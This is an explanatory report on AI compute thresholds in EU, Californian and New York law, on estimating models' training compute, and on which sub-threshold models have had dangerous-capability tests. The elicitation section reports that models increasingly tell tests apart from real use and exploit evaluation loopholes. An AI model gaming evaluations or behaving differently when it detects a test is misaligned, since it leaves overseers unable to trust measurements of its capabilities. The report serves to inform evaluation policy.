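# Dangerous-capability test results for AI models trained below regulatory compute thresholds

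## What are the compute thresholds, and what is a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, used to train an AI model, above which a law presumes risk or places duties on the model's developer. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Regulators use thresholds to decide which models deserve scrutiny, often before those models exist, while evaluations are done on the finished model. Most AI models fall below the thresholds, and evaluations of those models are the main evidence on whether the thresholds are set at a sensible level.

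### Training compute

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, then adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct token more likely. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, but the legal thresholds are totals.

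Nobody tallies the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate them. One starts from the design of the model. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, one of the Commission's examples, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula, a dense model with 70 billion parameters would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 24 trillion tokens.

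Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, analysts count only the active parameters, the ones a token passes through, as P. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold, even if it has several hundred billion parameters in total.

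The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that peak they reach in practice. In the Commission's example, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at an assumed 50% utilisation uses 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. Outsiders can use either formula if the developer publishes the inputs. Often it doesn't, and they can only estimate where the model stands relative to a threshold.

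Legislators liked this measure partly because a developer can estimate roughly how much compute a model will take before there is anything to test, since it has to reserve chips before a large run begins. They also had reason to think that compute indicated capability, because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. In *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, legislators called cumulative compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that more computing power in initial training still improves capabilities, although a growing share of the improvement now comes from techniques that developers apply afterwards. The European Commission's guidelines also call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

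### The European threshold

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, into two tiers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of the lower tier: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the Commission's online edition, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes it has once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps that figure. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force the same day. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose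 models on schedule.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

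The Article 55 duties do not automatically apply to a model below the compute threshold. This regulatory gap is widest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If the provider releases such a model under a free and open-source licence and earns nothing from it, most of the lower-tier documentation duties do not apply either, though the provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. This exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

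A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This presumption can be wrong for models on either side of the threshold. The provider of a model above it may argue that the model lacks such capabilities, but the provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the Commission's reading of the definition, the level of capability a model needs to qualify rises as the best models improve.

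The European Commission's FAQ explains that the Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if it judges that the model is as capable as the leading ones or has as large an impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after the Act's scientific panel raises an alert. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. In practice, somebody has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it. Capability alone could in theory put a model in the systemic-risk category without designation, but the guidelines explain that until the Commission adopts further rules on how to measure capability, only compute (the model's own, or that of certain modifications to an already advanced model) obliges a provider to notify the Commission.

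Which compute counts towards the total matters for models near the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release: the main training run, later fine-tuning, and generating non-public synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models, it must count the compute behind each one. The guidelines exclude compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, generating publicly available synthetic data, and training reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

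They also exclude the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A developer must count the compute used to produce those outputs if it keeps them private, but training the parent takes far more. Much of a small model's ability may therefore come from a training run that isn't counted in its total.

Providers may measure training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

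### The American thresholds

The 10^26 figure entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order among the regimes that set their thresholds by training compute and left out inference, the computation a model uses to answer a request. The EU threshold also leaves it out.

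California adopted an existing compute threshold, 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the statute defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained on broad data with more than that amount of compute. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Researchers use the term more loosely for a model that is among the most capable available at a given date, whatever compute went into it. A model may therefore match the best available while remaining outside the Californian definition.

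Developers of models above the compute threshold must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists whistleblower protections and a requirement to publish governance frameworks. That requirement applies to "large" frontier developers, which BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, describes as having annual revenues over $500 million. A framework must explain how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. This is mainly a duty to disclose, which is lighter than the European duty to evaluate.

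SB 53's definition contains no equivalent of designation, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations lies outside it however capable the model is. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version instead follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After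 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also made revenue, rather than compute, the test for which companies count as large frontier developers.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the main duty of every covered developer is to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies that only host, license or build on somebody else's model don't have this duty. New York requires incidents to be disclosed within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

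A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's, so "below the threshold" is ambiguous unless the jurisdiction is named.

### Kinds of evaluation

Article 55 requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify which tests to use. Testers use several kinds, which vary a lot in how much they show about real-world danger.

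The cheapest kind of evaluation is a set of knowledge questions, usually multiple choice. A harmless example is "Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?", with four options. Testers can put thousands of such questions to a model in an afternoon and compare its score with that of human specialists, or with the 25% that guessing would give. A high score is weak evidence of practical ability, because many people who could pass a written microbiology exam would be useless in a laboratory. The questions may also have appeared in the training data, in which case the score partly measures memory of the test.

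Multi-step tasks with tools are more demanding because the model has to act on what it knows and recover from its own mistakes. Testers connect the model to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again, which turns it into an agent. They might give it a small program that sorts dates in the wrong order, tell it to find and fix the fault, then run an automatic check. But the tester has done some of the work by choosing a self-contained problem that has a solution.

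A simulated environment removes some of that help. For instance, testers could build a mock office network of twenty machines, most of them irrelevant, and instruct the agent to find and restore a lost backup. The agent must discover how the network is laid out, ignore dead ends and carry information from one stage to the next. A long simulation is better evidence of real ability than a series of short puzzles, but it can still overstate the model's ability if the network has no alert defenders or if mistakes have no consequences.

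Controlled trials with people come closest to answering the question policymakers care about. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model and measure uplift, which is how much better the group with the model does. Suppose 80 people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf, 40 with a model and 40 with only a search engine. Judges score the loaves without knowing who used the model. If 12 people succeed with the model and 8 without it, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. A trial may therefore find no significant uplift because it had too few participants to detect it.

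For the most dangerous tasks, researchers test harmless stand-ins instead, such as growing a safe microbe, and must then argue that success at the stand-in is evidence about the real task. Even the best evidence is therefore indirect, and companies often have to act before it is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would provide such help.

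### Capability, refusal and harm

Reports on dangerous models often do not distinguish between what a model can do, what it refuses to do, and what harm would follow if it complied.

Capability is what a model can do without safeguards. Safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. A single test score can mix up capability and refusal. Suppose testers ask a model 100 difficult chemistry questions, and it refuses 60 and answers 40, getting 30 right. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong, and 75% if only the answered questions count. Neither score measures its capability, because nobody knows how it would have done on the other 60. A model with heavy safeguards can look less capable than it is on such a test, and a weaker model that answers everything can look more dangerous than it is.

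The reverse mistake is to test how readily a model complies with harmful requests and report the result as a measure of its capability. A model that agrees to plan a cyberattack may produce a plan that doesn't work.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk tier by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing a risk that the model still has. This rule is especially sensible for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the parameters can try to remove the refusals through further training.

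Harm depends on many factors outside the model. A program that exploits a software flaw does little damage if everyone has installed the fix. Correct instructions for a laboratory procedure are of little use to someone without equipment, materials or practice, or to an expert who already knows them. To estimate harm from a test score, an analyst has to make assumptions about who the attackers are, what else they could use and how well the defenders respond, and those assumptions are often less reliable than the score.

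### Elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. They can rewrite the prompt, provide worked examples, connect the model to better tools, allow it more time to reason, let it try repeatedly, or train it further on similar tasks. Bengio and colleagues note particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks when models spend more computation on intermediate steps before answering. A test that tightly limits that computation may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

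Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a task. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. Whether this matters depends on the task. Someone hunting for a software flaw can often check each attempt immediately and discard the failures, while someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover that a step was wrong.

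Failures are therefore hard to interpret. A model that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, using a 95% confidence bound, and better prompts or tools could raise that rate. A success proves that the capability exists, provided the model didn't cheat, but a failure shows only that the model didn't manage the task with this set-up and this many attempts. Uneven testing effort also distorts comparisons between models. A developer may spend months tuning tools for its own flagship, while an outside group may spend an afternoon testing an open-weight model with default settings. Some of the gap between their scores will then come from the difference in effort.

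A model's own behaviour can also distort test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole can raise a model's score even if it lacks the ability being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, evaluators can miss a dangerous capability.

Further training is the most laborious form of elicitation, and testers often skip it. For open-weight models it is also among the most realistic, because a malicious user can do the same. It need not trigger any legal duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A person could therefore use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming its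 provider.

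## Which tested models were trained with less compute than the thresholds?

Whether a model was trained with less compute than a threshold is usually an outsider's estimate. These estimates can be fairly good for open-weight models, because their developers often publish the numbers of active parameters and training tokens. They may be little better than guesses for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's services. Most published estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models.

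### The standard estimate, worked for DeepSeek V4-Pro

The usual estimate of the compute used in pre-training, the long first run on text, is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter for each token. Two make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition), two trace the error back through the network and two calculate how much the parameter should change.

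DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Using the total in the formula instead of the active parameters would overestimate the model's compute more than thirtyfold and place it above even the American thresholds.

The token count covers everything the model processes during training, so a text that it reads twice counts twice. DeepSeek gives "more than 32T" for the V4 series in its abstract and 33 trillion for V4-Pro in its introduction. The lower figure gives

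6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

and the higher one gives 9.7 × 10^24. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only by 6% and 3%. About 34 trillion tokens would have reached it. Since DeepSeek trained the model further after this stage, V4-Pro's status relative to 10^25 is undetermined. It is well below 10^26 on any plausible reading.

The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to an estimated 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure could be three times higher and still be below 10^25.

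### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the training done after pre-training. DeepSeek turned its pre-trained model into separate specialists for several domains, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. It trained each specialist first on high-quality examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours those that score well. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

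Roughly 0.8 to 1.5 trillion tokens of later training would bring V4-Pro to the 10^25-operation threshold. This estimate assumes reinforcement learning, which takes about eight operations per active parameter for each token instead of six, because the model has to generate text before it can learn from it. Developers do run later training stages this large. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, DeepSeek used 944 billion tokens just to adapt its earlier V3.2 model to a less compute-intensive attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each token to the others).

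It is also legally unclear whether the compute used to train DeepSeek's specialist models counts toward V4-Pro's total. The European Commission's guidelines count the training compute of merged models but not that of "parent" models in distillation, and the specialists could be classed as either. Even DeepSeek might therefore have trouble determining which side of the threshold V4-Pro is on.

Smaller omissions also lower the estimate. The formula ignores the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grow as texts get longer, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data. These omissions hardly matter for a model at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but almost any of them could matter for V4-Pro.

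A developer's failed runs and small experiments, which can be expensive, are also missing. Epoch AI compared the compute spending disclosed by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), with the cost of the final training runs for models they released a quarter later. The comparison helps estimate what a model costs to develop, but it doesn't affect the model's legal status in Europe, where failed experiments don't count toward the compute threshold.

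### Published estimates

The table lists eleven models from published capability tests. The training compute estimates come from Epoch AI's table of models and benchmark results, except the one for Llama 3.1-405B, which comes from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The confidence labels are Confident, Likely, Speculative and Unknown in the benchmark table, and High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative in the list.

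| Estimated position | Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Below 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely |
| Below 10^25 | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely |
| Below 10^25 | GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely |
| Below 10^25 | Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely |
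| Below 10^25 | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Below 10^25 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Above 10^26 | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |

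All seven models in the lowest band have open weights, partly because companies with closed models seldom publish the information needed to estimate training compute. Epoch AI thinks, based on their size, that the small versions of OpenAI's reasoning models (o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) were probably also trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it has no figure for them.

Kimi K2.5 has the highest estimate of the seven, but it would still need about 70% more compute to reach 10^25 FLOP. Analysts have to count its compute across two training runs, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI built it from an earlier model, K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot then trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make K2.5. The two runs total 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP,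 which is close to the published estimate, while the second run alone accounts for only half of that.

The compute estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot also built on K2, is about 40% higher than the formula gives for K2's pre-training. Later training may account for the difference. A similar percentage increase would raise the estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro to at least 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

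Epoch AI marks GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 as Confident while leaving their compute blank, so the label can't refer to compute alone. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less certain than "Likely" might suggest. In its list of large models, Epoch AI gives 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^25 and calls the estimate low-precision. It derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from comments by Anthropic suggesting that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. That range covers nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

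The compute estimate for Llama 3.1-405B is much more reliable, since Epoch AI could base it on the model's parameter count and dataset size. Grok 4's estimate is speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below 10^26.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer doesn't publish enough information, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a new model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score, and takes the median of these estimates.

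Epoch AI tested this method by holding out models with known training compute and estimating that compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true compute.

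Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, for example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true figure is 1.6 × 10^25 or 7.9 × 10^25, both of which are between the European and American thresholds. If it is off by a factor of 5, the true figure could be below the European threshold or above the American one.

Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute, so estimates based on benchmark scores tend to overstate the compute used to train newer models. Epoch AI declined to infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also doesn't use this method on reasoning models such as o1, because they do extra computation when they answer, which raises their scores.

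Compute estimates that analysts inferred from models' capabilities will correlate with capability even if actual compute does not predict it. Only models whose compute was estimated independently can provide evidence on whether compute predicts capability.

A model's classification sometimes depends on judgement. Inflection AI reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which the company had said took 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed the newer model used at least as much and listed it at 10^25 FLOP.

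Epoch AI, which specialises in estimating training compute, has a list from around mid-2025 of 33 models that it estimated used at least 10^25 FLOP. It named another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are two more recent open-weight models, and both have an undetermined status relative to 10^25.

For GLM-5.2, the best starting point is its predecessor. *GLM-5* gives 40 billion active parameters, out of 744 billion in total, and 28.5 trillion training tokens:

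6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers then used about 20 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the total, to adapt the model to sparse attention, which saves computation by ignoring less relevant tokens. Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour. GLM-5 was probably below 10^25, because later training would have had to use almost half as much compute as pre-training to bring it up to that level.

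GLM-5.2's parameter and token counts are unconfirmed. If it has 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5, it would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 42 trillion tokens, 13 trillion more than GLM-5 received. The version number suggests, though only weakly, that GLM-5.2 is an update to GLM-5 rather than a new model trained from scratch, and 13 trillion tokens would be a very large update.

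*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates models' parameter counts from how many facts they can recall. GLM-5 scored 0.737 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.722, which weakly suggests that they are about the same size. But GLM-4.7 scored 0.723 in its reasoning mode, even though its estimated training compute is about a third lower than GLM-5's, so similar scores don't show that two models were trained with similar amounts of compute.

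Kimi K3 is much larger, with 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, but Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, doesn't give a token count. Pre-training would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion, as it did for K2, pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. If it used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, pre-training took 2.1 × 10^25. Recent token counts for comparable models are closer to 33 trillion, so K3 is more likely to be above the threshold than below it, but this is a guess about Moonshot's choices.

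K3's strong performance doesn't show whether its training compute exceeded the thresholds either. Moonshot claims in *Kimi K3* (2026) that changes to the model's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. If that's right, a run of 10^25 FLOP with K3's methods would perform as well as a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with K2's.

The number of active parameters is sometimes almost enough to show that a model is below a threshold. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source family unrelated to Moonshot's K2, has 23 billion active parameters. To reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would need more than 72 trillion training tokens, over twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so it is very probably below the threshold.

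### At the frontier but below 10^26

Some very capable models fall between the European threshold of 10^25 and the Californian and New York thresholds of 10^26. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship when it was released in August 2025, is in this range according to Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Grok 4, released a month earlier, is above all three thresholds, with an estimated 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

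The calculation is firmer for Kimi K3, which would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, roughly five times V4-Pro's total. Unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of data or later training, K3 is below the American thresholds. It was still close to the best models available in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but argues that a broader measure puts it several months behind.

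It is harder to tell how many closed frontier models were also trained below the thresholds. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in the first half of 2026. Their developers presumably know whether each model used more than 10^26 FLOP, but outsiders cannot calculate this from published parameter and token counts, as they can for many open-weight models.

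## How often are models below the thresholds tested for dangerous capabilities?

Several surveys count what developers write about safety or review the reports of leading companies. They don't sort models by training compute, so they don't show what share of models below the thresholds anyone has tested for dangerous capabilities.

### What the surveys count

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, and 376 had fields about safety. They also searched the cards for keywords and found terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards for 256 models and terms about information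 security for 288.

A card that reported a biological test result would almost certainly contain one of those keywords, so at most about half of the cards report one. The true share is probably much lower, because Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any test. But some developers publish their test results in a separate technical report, which a search of model cards would miss.

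The number of keywords depended on who made the model and had almost no relation to how often people downloaded it. Meta and Google used many of the terms, while Alibaba used few for its Qwen models.

Closer reviews of test reports have focused on leading companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three frontier model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for describing chemical and biological tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, but only one prominent model from each.

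In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. These scores measure what companies promise to do, and companies can test more or less than they promise.

### Developers' own results for five releases

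The table shows, as of October 2026, whether five developers' releases from 2025 and 2026 came with dangerous-capability test results, only refusal test results, or neither.

| Release | Date | Developer's own results |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Capability: biology and cyber |
| Code World Model (Meta) | Report from 2026 | Capability: chemistry and biology |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Neither, in the model card |
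| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | Neither, for cyber |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Capability: cyber |

By the estimates in the previous section, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash are below 10^25 FLOP. The status of V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is undetermined. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it is very probably below.

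*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before and after training it to be as dangerous as possible in biology. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested Code World Model, a model for programming, on knowledge and experimental design, using public and private benchmarks. Some of the private benchmarks followed workflows for harmful biological agents or stand-ins for them. The model did no better than similar open models.

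DeepSeek's (2026) eight-page model card for V4 describes the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but contains no evaluation results. DeepSeek also published a technical report on V4, so the entry in the table applies only to the card.

The evidence on GLM-5.2 comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI compared its own findings with what the developer had reported. It noted that Z.ai had reported nothing on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The company had clearly run benchmarks, since it advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests.

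Two months later, by contrast, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and used the two weeks for safety testing with vetted security partners.

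Z.ai may have started reporting because it had a striking result. Even if developers generally do this, a model without reported results isn't necessarily weak. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though its developer had reported no cyber results.

Three of the five releases came with capability results. The five were not chosen at random, and they include nothing from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Mistral, Google or Nvidia. Even a random sample with the same result would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true share. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, provides some indirect evidence about Alibaba. It states that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss "without presenting comparable evaluations",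 but it doesn't name the models.

### Outside testers

When a developer reports no dangerous-capability test results, other organisations sometimes run the tests, and they can do so without the developer's help if the weights are public. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

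Closed models are harder for outsiders to test. For its comparison, CAISI measured the American models' capabilities using non-public versions with system-level safeguards switched off. An independent group without such access has to work around refusals, and may end up measuring how often the model refuses rather than what it can do.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government's equivalent of CAISI. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two of the leading open models, for its analysis of the gap in cyber capability between open and closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that safeguards hardly hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that AISI and CAISI also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

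SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, contributes mostly by writing tests that others use. OpenAI ran four of SecureBio's evaluations on gpt-oss and compared the results with those of rival models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. It also used Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as open-weight baselines. Some models therefore have dangerous-capability results only because a competitor needed a baseline for its own model. Meta's report likewise includes results for Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. These results are useful, but a company may put less effort into elicitation for a rival's model than for its own.

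The broadest set of tests came from China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested 18 models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It used a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and covered seven areas of risk, including cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and self-replication. Thirteen of the models were open, and judging by their size, all of these except Llama 3.1-405B are probably below 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory published a follow-up under the same title in February 2026.

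SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues work, assessed GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the main findings. SaferAI placed the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber benchmark on it, so at least the cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 can't be based on complete SaferAI scores for both models.

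CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step. Refusal rates depend heavily on how the tester words the request, so CAISI's findings are compatible with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks resembled the exploit-building ones.

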